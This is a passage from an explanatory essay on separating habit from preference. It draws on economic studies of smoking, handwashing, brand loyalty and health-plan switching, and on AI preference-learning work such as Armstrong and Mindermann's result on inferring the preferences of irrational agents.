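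| Change | Forward-looking stock | Myopic stock | Cue-driven habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement of a later price rise | Consumes less now | No change yet | No change yet |
| New surroundings, with the same prices and company | Little change | Little change | Habit weakens |
| Outcome becomes less valuable | Adjusts at once | Adjusts at once | Action persists for a time |

The popcorn experiments fit the last column better, because stale popcorn seemed to put off frequent popcorn eaters in a meeting room but not in the cinema. However, that evidence is fragile, and an economist could keep the stock model by giving each place its own stock. The two theories would then make the same prediction about a change of room and differ only in their predictions about stale popcorn.

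### Handwashing before the monitoring starts

Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2022) tested for forward-looking habit formation in rural India. The study covered 2,943 households in 105 villages in West Bengal (Global Handwashing Partnership, *Handwashing and Habit Formation*). The researchers gave randomly selected households soap dispensers with sensors that recorded when people used them. Some of these households also received reports on their handwashing, and others received the reports along with tickets for goods as a reward for washing daily (VoxDev, *Getting into the habit*).

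Both treatments increased handwashing compared with receiving only a dispenser, and the effects lasted well after the reports and rewards had stopped. To test for foresight, Hussam and colleagues told some households in advance that the returns to handwashing would change. Those expecting monitoring washed their hands more before it began. Becker and Murphy's model predicts this for a beneficial habit, because a household that will soon have an extra reason to wash gains by building the habit early.

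The persistence alone could have several causes. Families may have come to value clean hands, or they may have noticed that their children were healthier, since the children's average height and weight improved in all the groups with dispensers. Washing before a meal also easily becomes a cue-driven habit, because the meal comes at the same point in the routine each day. The early increase is better evidence of foresight, but the announcement may have reminded people to wash or made washing seem more important. A household could respond to either without planning to build a habit.

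People showed little foresight in the phone experiment, cutting back only slightly before the payments began. Together, the experiments suggest that people can anticipate their habits, but that economists shouldn't assume they do so fully.

### Brand preferences that survive a move

Past consumption may affect choices for much longer than either experiment could measure. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012) combined records of Americans' purchases of packaged goods with records of where they had lived. Suppose two neighbours shop in the same supermarket, but one grew up where a different brand of coffee was dominant. Both now see the same shelves, prices and local advertising. If people who moved from that area consistently buy more of its leading brand than their new neighbours do, the difference probably comes from their past. This is harder to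 establish from ordinary shopping records, because a loyal customer may always have liked the brand.

The researchers conclude that past experience shapes brand preferences, and that these preferences last a long time and explain 40% of the geographic variation in market shares. That figure describes differences between places, not the share of purchases that are habitual. Most people could still be buying a brand because it is cheap or easy to find.

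The students who changed university kept their habits only when some part of the old setting remained. The shoppers kept their brand preferences after moving to a new area, but they also kept part of their old setting, since the package is itself a cue and looks the same in every supermarket. The shopper study can therefore show that the past matters, but not whether people reach for a familiar label or prefer what is inside it.

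The slides for *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* list habit, learning, advertising and the influence of other people as possible sources of brand preferences. An earlier draft, *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (2010), reports that how long these preferences last is related to how heavily companies advertise a type of product and how visible its consumption is to others. Repetition at home is unlikely to explain this pattern by itself. Some shoppers may have learned to associate a brand with quality or with the people they grew up among, in which case their purchases reflect what they now want.

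### Cigarettes and milk

Becker and Murphy's evidence for foresight came mainly from smoking. The US Surgeon General's first report on its dangers appeared in 1964, and eleven years later Americans were smoking 34% fewer cigarettes per person. Becker and Murphy argue that this contradicts the view that most smokers ignore the future. Some smokers clearly responded to the news, but a lower average doesn't show that most did. Some may also have quit because cigarettes had become frightening or embarrassing, an immediate reason to stop that requires no foresight.

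They also cite estimates, based on their model, that a permanent 10% rise in the price of cigarettes would eventually reduce smoking by about 6%. Most earlier estimates implied a fall of 4% to 5%. A large long-run response fits the model, because smoking less today reduces the stock and with it the desire to smoke later, but the same would be true of a myopic smoker.

To test for foresight, economists often estimate an equation in which present consumption depends on consumption in the previous and following periods as well as on price:

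c(t) = θ × c(t − 1) + β × θ × c(t + 1) + effects of price.

Here β is the discount factor, and θ measures how closely consumption in one period is tied to consumption in the next. If people plan ahead, the amount they expect to smoke next year should affect how much they smoke now. *Why do European consumers smoke* (Escario and Molina, 2001) is one test of the rational addiction model on tobacco.

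In *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the standard model of rational addiction to milk, eggs and oranges and found that these also looked rationally addictive. Few people decide how much milk to drink today by considering how much they will drink next year, so the test probably gives false positives.

Suppose, for example, that milk consumption changes slowly because the number of children in a country changes slowly, and that nobody plans ahead. Each year's deviation from the long-run average is 0.9 times the previous year's, plus random variation. If we predict this year's consumption from last year's and next year's, both get a coefficient of 0.9 / (1 + 0.9²), or about 0.50. The ratio of the coefficients implies a β of 1, so an economist could wrongly conclude that milk drinkers are addicted and value the future as much as the present.

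Researchers try to avoid this error by using past and future prices to isolate changes in consumption that have an outside cause. Auld and Grootendorst found in simulations that spurious results were still likely when consumption was strongly correlated from one period to the next, or when even a small part of the variation in prices was related to demand. Some common statistical choices also produced them. They concluded that time-series data are often insufficient to distinguish rational addiction from ordinary persistence in consumption. This doesn't show that smokers lack foresight, but a positive result for cigarettes is weak evidence that they have it, because the same test also gives a positive result for milk.

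### Testing habits without choosing an equation

The cigarette studies depend on a particular equation, so a negative result might only mean that the equation was wrong. *Habits Revealed* (Crawford, 2009) avoids this problem by testing whether any well-behaved utility function could make all of a household's recorded purchases optimal, assuming that satisfaction depends on present consumption and on last period's consumption of the habit-forming good.

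The test splits the price of that good into two parts. Suppose a packet of cigarettes costs €4. The household might value smoking it now at €5 and expect it to reduce later satisfaction by €1, so the packet is worth exactly its price. Nobody can observe these two amounts, so a computer searches for values that add up to the market price in every period. The values must also fit the household's purchases, which broadly means the household buys less of something when the implied price is higher. The computer repeats the search for different discount rates. If no combination works, the household fails the test.

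Crawford applied the test to 2,388 Spanish households that bought tobacco, using up to eight quarters of data on each. He compared the habit model with two others. The static model requires only that households spend each quarter's budget consistently. The life-cycle model also requires them to plan their spending across quarters, but assumes that habit has no effect. He estimated how often households would fail each model's test if they spent at random. The table gives the corresponding pass rates.

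| Model | Actual households that passed | Random spending that would pass | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 97.2% | 96.1% | +1.1 |
| Life-cycle, no habits | 4.6% | 3.1% | +1.5 |
| Habits lasting one quarter | 24.4% | 24.6% | −0.2 |

Allowing for habits raised the pass rate from about 5% to 24%, but random spending would pass the habit test just as often. The model's extra flexibility could therefore account for the whole increase.

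Some households may have failed because Crawford used national prices and interest rates instead of the ones each household faced. He calculates that changing the interest rate by half a percentage point would reconcile half of the failing households with the model. We can't judge how impressive this is without knowing how often the same allowance would make random spending fit the model. *I'll never forget my first cigarette* (2013) uses a model in which all past smoking contributes to a lasting stock. On Spanish cigarette data, this model had greater predictive success than either the one with short-lived habits or the life-cycle model. A memory of one quarter may be too short for smoking.

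A household can pass a model's test without having the habits the model describes. Crawford points out that some households pass all three tests, and that the three models can't all be right. Quarterly totals also smooth out weekly purchases, and that smoothness can look like habit. Passing doesn't show that past smoking made someone value cigarettes more, because a cue that prompted them to smoke could produce the same quarterly record.

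A failure of the test is just as hard to interpret. The habit model assumes that the household acts as one person and foresees future prices perfectly, so a smoker with a strong habit could fail the test because he didn't foresee a tax rise.

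## Why a record of choices cannot by itself separate habit from preference

Crawford's test used quarterly totals, but the order of someone's individual choices gives an observer more evidence. If Ana takes 13 pastries in a row and then 7 pieces of fruit, an observer has some reason to suspect a habit. A habit is less likely if she switches back and forth, even though the totals are the same. Economists have long used the order of choices to look for habit, but to get an answer they have to make assumptions about people's tastes that they can't fully check against the choices.

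### What the order of choices adds

The earlier model of Ana's habit let it build up over many mornings. A simpler version counts only her last choice:

log odds of pastry = u + κ if she last took the pastry,

log odds of pastry = u − κ if she last took the fruit.

Suppose Ana mildly prefers fruit, with u = −0.5, and has a strong habit, with κ = 3.5. After a pastry, the log odds of another are +3, so she repeats it with probability 0.95. After fruit, the log odds of a pastry are −4, so she repeats the fruit with probability 0.98. If she took a pastry yesterday, she should take one on about 66% of the next 20 mornings, which is close to her actual 13 out of 20. Her chance of taking a pastry gradually falls, and in the long run she takes one on only about 27% of mornings.

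Totals alone would again mislead a learner, first about the sign of u and later about its size, but the two repeat rates give the right answer. Converted back to log odds, they are +3 for a pastry after a pastry and −4 for a pastry after fruit. Their average is u, and half the difference between them is κ:

u = (3 + (−4)) / 2 = −0.5,

κ = (3 − (−4)) / 2 = 3.5.

A habit raises both repeat rates, whereas a preference raises one and lowers the other. Ana's preference therefore shows up only in the small gap between her repeat rates of 0.95 and 0.98.

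Measuring that gap takes a lot of data. Ana stays with pastries for about 21 mornings at a time and with fruit for about 56, so she switches once in each direction roughly every 77 mornings. A learner would need about 770 mornings, or three years at work, to see ten switches each way. If the learner has only 20 mornings, 13 with pastries followed by 7 with fruit, the record contains no switch from fruit back to pastry, and the formula gives an infinite κ.

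### The same pattern without any habit

The formula also assumes that the model is right. Suppose nobody in the office has a habit. Half the staff love pastries and take one on 95% of mornings, whatever they had the day before. The other half prefer fruit and take a pastry on 5% of mornings. An observer pools everyone's choices and counts how often a pastry follows a pastry.

The chance that a pastry lover takes pastries on two given mornings in a row is 0.95², or 0.9025. For a fruit lover it is 0.05², or 0.0025. The average is 0.4525, and half of all choices are pastries, so a pastry follows a pastry 0.4525 / 0.5 = 90.5% of the time. Fruit follows fruit equally often. The formula gives

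κ = ln(0.905 / 0.095) ≈ 2.25,

although the true κ is zero for everyone. It also gives u = 0, as if the staff didn't care what they ate, when in fact everyone has a strong preference one way or the other. The error arises because yesterday's choice is a clue to which group a person belongs to. Someone who took a pastry yesterday is probably a pastry lover, so she will probably take one today.

Economists use "state dependence" to mean a causal effect of past choices on present ones, and "heterogeneity" to mean lasting differences in taste between people. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, discusses the problem of distinguishing them in settings such as accidents, employment and unemployment. For example, people who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed later. This may be because unemployment damaged their prospects, or because they were less employable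 all along.

Studying each person separately helps only if the record includes enough departures from that person's usual choice. A pastry lover without a habit takes a pastry 95% of the time, whether she last took pastry or fruit, so her own record wouldn't suggest a habit. But she takes fruit on only one morning in 20, so a month of records gives about one chance to see what she chooses after fruit. Most shopping records have the same problem, because people who like a brand rarely buy another.

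Researchers therefore usually estimate how tastes vary across the whole group and use that to interpret each person's short record. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2009), in *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia*, point out that earlier studies generally assumed tastes follow a bell curve. If shoppers fall into two camps, one that loves a brand and one that dislikes it, a bell curve fitted to them is centred between the camps, where there are few shoppers. It understates how much shoppers differ, so the model wrongly attributes some of their repeat buying to the effect of past purchases.

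Dubé and colleagues instead used a mixture of several bell curves, which can have more than one peak. They applied it to purchases of refrigerated orange juice by 355 households and of margarine by 429 in a Midwestern city between 1993 and 1995. Past purchases still seemed to matter, so the effect wasn't simply a result of assuming a bell curve. This answers the objection that the effect only reflects fixed differences between people.

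Studying each person separately doesn't deal with tastes that change, because the variation is within the person. Suppose Ana has no habit, but over 200 mornings her chance of taking a pastry falls steadily from 95% to 5% as she comes to like them less. A pastry follows a pastry about 63% of the time, because most of her pastries come in the early weeks when she still likes them. A pastry follows fruit only about 36% of the time. The formula gives a κ of about 0.55, although the true value is again zero. If her taste instead stays at one extreme for 100 mornings on average before flipping to the other, the estimate is about 2.16, almost as high as in the pooled office.

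Dubé and colleagues considered a version of this problem in which the random part of a shopper's taste carries over from one purchase to the next. They concluded that this carryover in taste was unlikely to explain the persistence they observed. Their data had an advantage over Ana's counter because supermarkets often cut prices, and a discount can lead someone to buy a brand she wouldn't otherwise have chosen. If her purchase creates loyalty, she should be more likely to buy that brand again at full price. If her taste was just drifting, the discount should make no difference to what she buys later.

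### Why more data doesn't settle it

A learner with unlimited data on choices alone still could not separate habit from preference. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that no amount of such data could single out one explanation. The argument has four steps.

1. To say that Ana took a pastry today out of habit is to compare two things: what she took after yesterday's pastry, and what she would have taken this morning if she had eaten fruit yesterday.
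2. Each morning has only one yesterday, so nobody can observe both.
3. Other mornings and other people can stand in for the missing observation only if we assume that tastes were the same then, or differed in some known way.
4. Without such an assumption, we can always suppose that Ana would have taken the pastry this morning in either case, and do the same for every other choice in the record.

The supposition that Ana wanted a pastry on each morning she took one, and fruit on the others, fits any record of her choices perfectly and involves no habit.

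Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2024), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs*, prove for any number of brands that a record of choices cannot by itself separate habit from preference. They build on a model that Torgovitsky (2019), in *Nonparametric Inference on State Dependence in Unemployment*, developed for outcomes such as having a job or not. They measure habit as the share of people who would choose a brand if they had bought it last time, but something else if they had last bought some other brand. Without further restrictions, the lowest share that fits the data is always zero.

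A record of choices does set an upper limit on how many of them were habitual. If Ana takes fruit the day after a pastry, she can't have been repeating herself out of habit that morning. With two options, the share of habitual choices therefore can't exceed the share of repeats. If she has a pastry on 13 mornings and then fruit on 7, and also had a pastry the day before the first of them, 19 of the 20 choices are repeats, so anything from 0% to 95% of the choices could be habitual. With three or more options the limit is looser, because someone who switches from brand B to brand C might still have bought brand A again if she had bought A last time.

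The fourth step lets tastes vary freely from one morning to the next, but the argument needs this assumption only to explain switches, and people do sometimes want a change. A stable taste can explain repeated purchases, since a shopper who has always liked a coffee would buy it 30 times whatever she had bought the time before. The argument doesn't require her to have made up her mind afresh each time and happened to reach the same conclusion, which few people would believe.

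### How assumptions change the answer

Kong and colleagues use a small example to show how much depends on the assumptions. In a version adapted to the office, Ben takes fruit, fruit, pastry over three mornings, and Carla takes fruit, pastry, pastry. Each repeats the previous morning's choice once, so the record alone allows anywhere from none to half of their choices on the last two mornings to be habitual.

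If we assume stationarity, the mix of ways people would respond to their last choice is the same on both mornings. On the third morning both took a pastry, so neither would have taken fruit regardless of their last choice. By stationarity, nobody would have done so on the second morning either. But Ben took fruit that morning after having fruit the day before, so he must have been repeating himself, and would have taken a pastry if he had started with one. Exactly half the people were therefore habitual on the second morning and, by stationarity, on the third.

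Assume instead that people who chose a pastry last time would be at least as inclined to choose one now as people who didn't, if both had last eaten the same thing. This seems reasonable, because people who like pastries tend to choose them. On the third morning, Ben took a pastry after fruit. Carla, who had chosen a pastry the day before, must be at least as keen, so she too would have taken one after fruit, which means her repeat wasn't a habit. Under this assumption, the share of habitual choices is between 0% and 25%.

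So two plausible assumptions give incompatible answers from the same six choices. Stationarity gives such a definite answer because, under stationarity, underlying tastes stay the same, so only past choices can explain why pastries rose from half the choices to all of them. If the share had been the same on both mornings, stationarity would again have allowed zero habit. Anyone who thought that Ben and Carla had both come to like pastries more would reject the assumption.

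### Habit in the supermarket

Kong and colleagues applied both assumptions to the purchases of American households between 2004 and 2007, in eight categories: coffee, deodorant, mayonnaise, margarine, peanut butter, spaghetti sauce, toothbrushes and yogurt. The samples ranged from 505 households for toothbrushes to 4,143 for peanut butter. In their main analysis they compared the leading brand in each category with all its rivals combined, using each household's last six purchases.

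One assumption that helps separate habit from preference is that past prices affect today's choices only through past purchases. Suppose two groups of shoppers see the same prices today, but only one group found the leading brand on sale last time. If the groups buy different brands today, the assumption implies that the difference comes from what they bought last time. The assumption would fail if, for example, shoppers who remembered the sale refused to pay full price. It still deals with drifting tastes better than stationarity does, because a shop doesn't time its discounts to suit one shopper's changing moods.

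With all three assumptions, Kong and colleagues estimate that habit accounts for at least 10.8% and at most 72.2% of choices across the categories. With the price assumption alone, they ruled out zero habit in every category. The assumption that past buyers are keener mostly lowered the upper limit, and in six categories habit explained no more than 62.7% of choices.

Kong and colleagues also analysed repeat purchases separately. Between 73% and 91% of purchases in each category came from repeat buyers. For the leading brand, the researchers could attribute at least 10.5% of repeat purchases to the effect of the previous one, whereas a naive observer might attribute nearly all of them to loyalty. Allowing for sampling error, the minimum could be as low as 4% for peanut butter, 5% for spaghetti sauce and 8% for yogurt.

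These results are good evidence that past purchases affect present ones, but the range is wide. A shopper who has bought the same mayonnaise ten times might do so out of habit or because they like it, and the study can't show which. The assumptions are only partly testable. Kong and colleagues checked whether any account of the data could satisfy them all, and usually found that one could. The toothbrush data contradicted every combination except the price assumption by itself. They left out the assumption that buying a brand never makes someone less likely to buy it next time, because in most cases no account of the data could satisfy it along with the others.

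### Records that begin in the middle

Another difficulty, called the initial-conditions problem, arises because records rarely start with a person's first choice. A household may have been buying margarine for 20 years before a researcher begins watching it. Its earlier choices depended on its tastes, and they also affect what it buys when the record starts.

Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, examine two common ways of handling the start of a household's purchase record. Some researchers treat the first recorded brand as unrelated to the household's taste. If the household keeps buying that brand, they attribute to habit some repetition that is due to taste, and so overestimate habit. Others assume that the household had no loyalty to any brand when the record began. They attribute to taste some of the early repetition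 that is due to habit, and so underestimate habit.

In simulations, both shortcuts gave biased answers even with longer records than researchers usually have. The estimated effect of past choices could be wrong by a factor of 2 to 2.5. When Simonov and colleagues reanalysed the margarine data that Dubé and colleagues had used, they concluded that the earlier study had underestimated loyalty by more than half. The two shortcuts err in opposite directions, so the true effect usually lies between their estimates. Both estimates came out at zero in simulations without habit, so if both are clearly above zero, there is probably some habit.

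Their own correction estimates each household's starting loyalty along with its tastes, by assuming that the household had settled into its long-run pattern before the record began. This makes sense for margarine, a familiar product with established brands, but not for Ana, who changed her mind just before her record began. With u = −0.5 and κ = 3.5, her long-run pattern gives only a 27% chance that her last choice before the record was a pastry, although it certainly was. A learner who relied on the correction would be assuming away the main difficulty in her case, that her habits haven't caught up with her preferences.

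### Other reasons for repeating a choice

Even if we could show that Ana's past choices affect her present one, the cause might not be habit in the sense of a cue prompting an action. The table lists several reasons she might take a pastry again.

| Reason | At the counter | Does yesterday's choice affect today's? |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | The familiar counter prompts the usual action | Yes |
| Lasting taste | She has always liked pastries more | No |
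| Drifting taste | She has been in the mood for pastries lately | No |
| Search cost | She knows where the pastries are but would have to look for the fruit | Yes |
| Learning | She knows what the pastries are like and is unsure about the fruit | Yes, until she has tried both enough |
| Switching cost | She has a standing order and would have to fill in a form to change it | Yes |
| Inattention | She has a standing order and doesn't notice that the menu has changed | Yes, through the order |

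Economists often describe habit as a psychological switching cost, so a study that finds "switching costs" may belong in any of several rows. An acquired taste, as in Becker and Murphy's model, would also count as an effect of past choices.

To check for search costs, Dubé and colleagues used in-store advertising, which makes a rival brand easier to find. If people stuck to their usual brand only to avoid looking for another, many should switch when a rival is advertised. Dubé and colleagues couldn't exclude search costs entirely but concluded that they weren't the main reason people stuck to the same brand.

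Kong and colleagues ran a similar check on repeat buyers who had passed a display for a competing brand. They had estimated that past purchases explained between 21% and 86% of repeat purchases of the leading coffee. Among shoppers who had seen a rival's display, the range was 14% to 100%. The lower limit was above zero in six of the eight categories, but sampling error could explain that in two of those six. Kong and colleagues' claim to have ruled out search costs seems right for coffee, deodorant, peanut butter and spaghetti sauce, but too strong for the other four categories.

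Learning should fade with experience. A shopper who has tried every margarine has little left to find out, so her pattern of choices should stabilise, whereas a habit can go on affecting her choices indefinitely. Dubé and colleagues looked for such a change and found little sign of it. Kong and colleagues exclude learning by assuming stationarity, so their case against learning is only as convincing as that assumption.

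These distinctions matter a great deal in health insurance, where people often keep the same plan for years. *Unobserved Heterogeneity, State Dependence, and Health Plan Choices* (Pakes, Porter and colleagues, 2021) examines a subsidised insurance programme for people on low incomes in Massachusetts from 2009 to 2014. Someone might stay with a plan because changing is a nuisance or because the plan covers the doctor she has seen for years. The second reason is a preference, and researchers find it hard to observe because it depends on where she lives and whom she trusts.

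Pakes and colleagues therefore let each person have her own lasting taste for each plan, and looked at how people responded to changes in price. Suppose a plan becomes much more expensive one year and some members leave. The next year, its price falls by more than it rose. Since the plan is now cheaper than when they chose it, people who left only because of the price should tend to come back. The more of them stay away, the larger the cost of switching must be.

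Pakes and colleagues estimated the cost of switching plans at $20 to $57 a month, making few assumptions about the random part of people's choices. Assuming a particular form for the random part narrowed the range to $32–$56. Standard models that didn't allow for each person's own taste for each plan produced estimates of $77 to $118. The plans' average premiums ranged from $48 to $62 a month, so the standard models implied that people would pay more than a typical premium to avoid switching. Much of the apparent reluctance to switch was probably satisfaction with the plan.

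This is the error from the pastry office on a larger scale, and correcting it reduced the estimate by at least a quarter and probably by half or more. But the correction covers only lasting tastes. Pakes and colleagues assume that the random part of a person's taste doesn't carry over from one year to the next. If someone left her plan because of the price and then found a doctor she liked in the new one, they would count her reason for staying as a switching cost. They also don't try to identify the source of switching costs. A member who never opened the letter about the new prices would look just like one who read it and dreaded the paperwork.

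Regulators need to know why people stay in their plans. If people stay because they don't pay attention, a reminder may help them find a better plan. If they stay because they like what they have, encouraging a greater variety of plans might do more good. Pakes and colleagues also cite work by the economist Benjamin Handel (2013) on how persistence in these markets may interact with adverse selection, the tendency of some plans to attract people whose care costs more. A policy that got people to switch could then change premiums for everyone.

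### Inferring what an irrational person wants

Even if a learner overcame all these problems and had a completely accurate model of what Ana would do in every situation, including ones that never arise, it couldn't deduce what she wants. The model would show, for instance, that she takes a pastry 95% of the time after a pastry and 2% of the time after fruit, and that her past choices cause the difference.

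As with Becker and Murphy's stock of past consumption, the same equation can be read in two ways. Either Ana prefers fruit by 0.5 and a habit can stop her from choosing it, or κ is part of what she wants, so that after a pastry she prefers another by 3. We can't tell which is right by watching her choose.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this result. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says how much she wants each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into what she does. The planner contains all her skill, her biases and her habits. Her policy π is the complete list of what she would do in each situation, so

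p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that produces π when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces π. Any reward function is therefore compatible with any behaviour.

Three extreme explanations fit Ana's behaviour as well as the sensible one does. In the first, she wants nothing and simply behaves as she does. In the second, she wants to do exactly what she does in every situation and always succeeds, much as in Rawat and Rust's example of a reward that only restates her choices. In the third, she wants the opposite of everything she does and fails every time. Many less trivial explanations also fit.

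Researchers on inverse reinforcement learning already knew that different rewards can produce the same behaviour. They can often reduce that ambiguity by watching a perfectly rational person in more environments, since a reward that fits her choices in one place may not fit them in another. Observing more environments doesn't help when her degree of rationality is unknown, because the theorem already assumes that the learner knows her whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that the possible harm is also large. The result concerns regret, the value a person loses because a helper didn't act in the best way for her. Whatever the helper does, some reward compatible with her behaviour would make its regret at least half the worst possible.

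### Why simplicity doesn't rescue the inference

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity is not enough to rule out the idea that Ana wants the opposite of everything she does, even though that idea sounds contrived.

They measure an explanation's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that produces a planner and a reward that fit Ana's behaviour can also produce her policy, by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines turn that policy into one of the three extreme explanations. So in any reasonable programming language, those three are at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation that fits her behaviour.

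A similar trick reverses her preferences. If we start with the correct planner and reward, multiply every reward by −1, and have the planner multiply the rewards by −1 again before using them, the two changes cancel out. Her behaviour is the same, and the program is only a few characters longer. A learner relying on simplicity therefore has little reason to favour "Ana prefers fruit but has a pastry habit" over "Ana prefers pastries but a quirk makes her pursue what she likes less".

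These results show that some bad explanations are almost as simple as any good one. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the bad ones, and they give three arguments. First, a reasonable explanation has to include the exact size of every bias. For example, it should account for why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Second, people disagree about what counts as irrational, and even contradict themselves, so choosing one account of human error requires information that isn't in the behaviour. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method without finding one.

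Critics have replied that these arguments show that the reasonable explanation is complex, but not that it is more complex than the behaviour it explains. Ana's behaviour is complex too. If her brain combines a liking for fruit with a habit of taking pastries, the shortest program that reproduces her choices might do the same. The extreme explanations have to contain her choices in some form, so they would need that program plus a few extra lines, which would make the reasonable explanation the simplest.

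Defenders of the conjecture answer that a reasonable explanation must also state how far Ana goes wrong in each situation. The extreme explanations don't need this detail, because in two of them she never makes a mistake and in the third she makes only mistakes. Unless there is a simple way to work out her mistakes from her behaviour, including them makes the explanation longer. Nobody has found such a method, but that doesn't prove none exists.

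Another objection is that the argument would undermine science in general. A physicist could also "explain" every event with a law that just lists those events, and this law would be no more complex than the events. Yet physicists seem to do well by looking for simple laws. The usual answer is that physicists mainly want to predict events, and a learner who only wants to predict Ana's choices can do that from her policy without working out what she wants. Critics reply that physicists also want to know what would have happened under different conditions, and a list of events is no use for that.

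The critics are right that the conjecture is unproven, and it may be false. But the reversed explanation is still a problem for them. It is so close in length to the original that the programming language could determine which is shorter, and a difference that depends on the language is a poor basis for deciding whether to give Ana fruit.

However, we can exclude the reversed explanation with a very weak assumption, that people are generally better than chance at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake. They note that people routinely judge what others want and where others go wrong, and often agree with each other. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from watching behaviour alone. *Preferences as an instinctive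 stance* describes attributing preferences to someone as a stance we take to satisfy her wishes, rather than to predict her better.

The theorem therefore leaves open the possibility of learning what Ana wants, but it shows that the learner has to start with an assumption about how wants lead to actions, and that its conclusions depend on that assumption. Even in the devaluation experiments, the researchers had to assume that the rats or people no longer wanted the food.

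## Preference-learning algorithms and habitual users

Most programs that learn preferences from behaviour assume noisy but otherwise rational choice, which leaves out habit.

Suppose a program starts by giving a 50% probability to each of two possibilities, that Ana prefers pastries by 1 and that she prefers fruit by 1. If it assumes she has no habit, her 13 pastries in 20 mornings are about 400 times as likely under the first possibility as under the second. The program therefore lowers the probability of her true preference, fruit, to about 0.25%, a less accurate estimate than the 50% it would have kept by ignoring her choices.

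In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found the same problem with other biases. They used simulated people because a real person's reward function is unknown, so a learner's estimate of it can't be checked. The simulated people had biases such as short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion or overconfidence in their control of events, but none had habits. A learner that assumed these people's mistakes were random could do worse than one that kept its initial guess about their rewards.

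However, when the learner had a correct model of a person's bias, it could learn more than it would from a perfectly rational person. In one example, a rational driver behaves the same way whether or not she likes speed, so watching her reveals nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if she likes speed and stays in her lane if she doesn't.

A known habit can help in the same way. If the learner knew that Ana's habit weight was 1.62, each morning's choice would give it about 16% more information about u than if she had no habit, because her choices would be more evenly balanced. But if the known weight were 5, she would take the pastry on 98% of mornings, and each choice would give the learner less than a tenth as much information as if she had no habit.

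### Inferring preferences and biases together

In practice the learner doesn't know the bias, so it has to infer it along with the preference. Evans and colleagues showed in 2016 how to do this. Their learner considers many possible people, who differ in how much they value each restaurant in town, which restaurants they believe are open, how much random error they make and how they treat delays. It then applies Bayes' rule:

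P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person).

Some of these people discount hyperbolically, which means that an outcome d steps away is worth 1 / (1 + kd) of its immediate value. With k = 1 and one step per day, such a person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 she takes $100 immediately over $110 the next day. She may be naive and fail to foresee this change, or sophisticated and plan around it.

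In one simulation, Alice heads for the vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had just wanted a doughnut, she could have gone to an identical shop nearer her starting point. The learner infers that she either makes many random errors or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, or she wouldn't have set off for it, but not so much more that she could resist temptation. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, and takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. If the learner allows for false beliefs, it also infers that Beth may have been heading for a noodle shop she didn't know was closed.

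Evans and colleagues compared the learner's conclusions with people's. Of 50 people who saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once, 54% thought she preferred the café, close to the learner's probability of 0.59. The reported interval for the 54% figure, 47% to 61%, includes 50%. Agreement between the learner and human judges also doesn't prove that either is right, and the researchers call for other ways to evaluate such programs.

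Their model has no habit term, but we can add one to the rule for choosing an action:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(EU(a) + κ × H(a)).

Here EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, with the scale of random error set to one, and H(a) is its repetition strength. The learner would update H after each action it observed, then multiply the probabilities of all the actions to get the likelihood of the whole record. It would also have to infer how quickly habits change, how strong each habit was when the record began, and the value of κ.

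This wouldn't immediately tell the learner what Ana wants. While her pastry habit is at full strength, a preference of +0.62 with no habit and a preference of −1 with κ = 1.62 predict the same behaviour. The learner's relative confidence in the two therefore doesn't change, but it no longer rules out the true explanation.

A longer record helps the learner distinguish habit from preference if Ana's preference stays the same. With the slow rate of habit change assumed earlier (α_H = 0.01), she would have only about a 23% chance of taking the pastry by the 200th morning, whereas someone with a constant preference of +0.62 and no habit would still have a 65% chance. If she took 5 pastries in 20 mornings at that point, that result would be over 700 times as likely under the habit explanation as under the constant preference. But choices alone can't separate habit from a changing taste, so the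 learner would also have to assume that her liking for pastries hadn't faded.

### Two systems and a doughnut

*Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* models a person as two systems. System 1 is fast and automatic, and gets a reward of 1 from a doughnut and 0 from a kale smoothie. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and gets −1 from the doughnut and 1 from the smoothie. System 2 makes the final choice, but overruling system 1 incurs a penalty of ψ times the reward that system 1 loses. The doughnut is therefore worth −1 overall and the smoothie 1 − ψ, so the person takes the smoothie if ψ is below 2.

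The smoothie becomes relatively more attractive if she chooses today what to eat tomorrow. Suppose system 1 multiplies tomorrow's rewards by 0.6 and system 2 by 0.99. She then chooses the smoothie if ψ is below 2 × 0.99 / 0.6 = 3.3. Someone with a ψ of 3 would eat a doughnut today and order a smoothie for tomorrow.

The paper simulates people like this walking around a grid that contains both foods, with ψ set to 5. They walk around the doughnut to reach the smoothie if they start in the corner, but eat the doughnut if they start close to it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning fits a single reward function to this behaviour and infers that they like doughnuts. A program that acted on this inference would offer a doughnut to someone who would be better off with nothing by system 2's standard. A learner with the correct two-system model inferred that only system 1 liked doughnuts.

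Adding a second system didn't always help. System 1 may act as if it will control behaviour from tomorrow on, or it may allow for system 2's future interference. A learner that wrongly assumed system 1 ignored this interference inferred the wrong preferences, while one that wrongly assumed system 1 allowed for it still got the order of preferences right.

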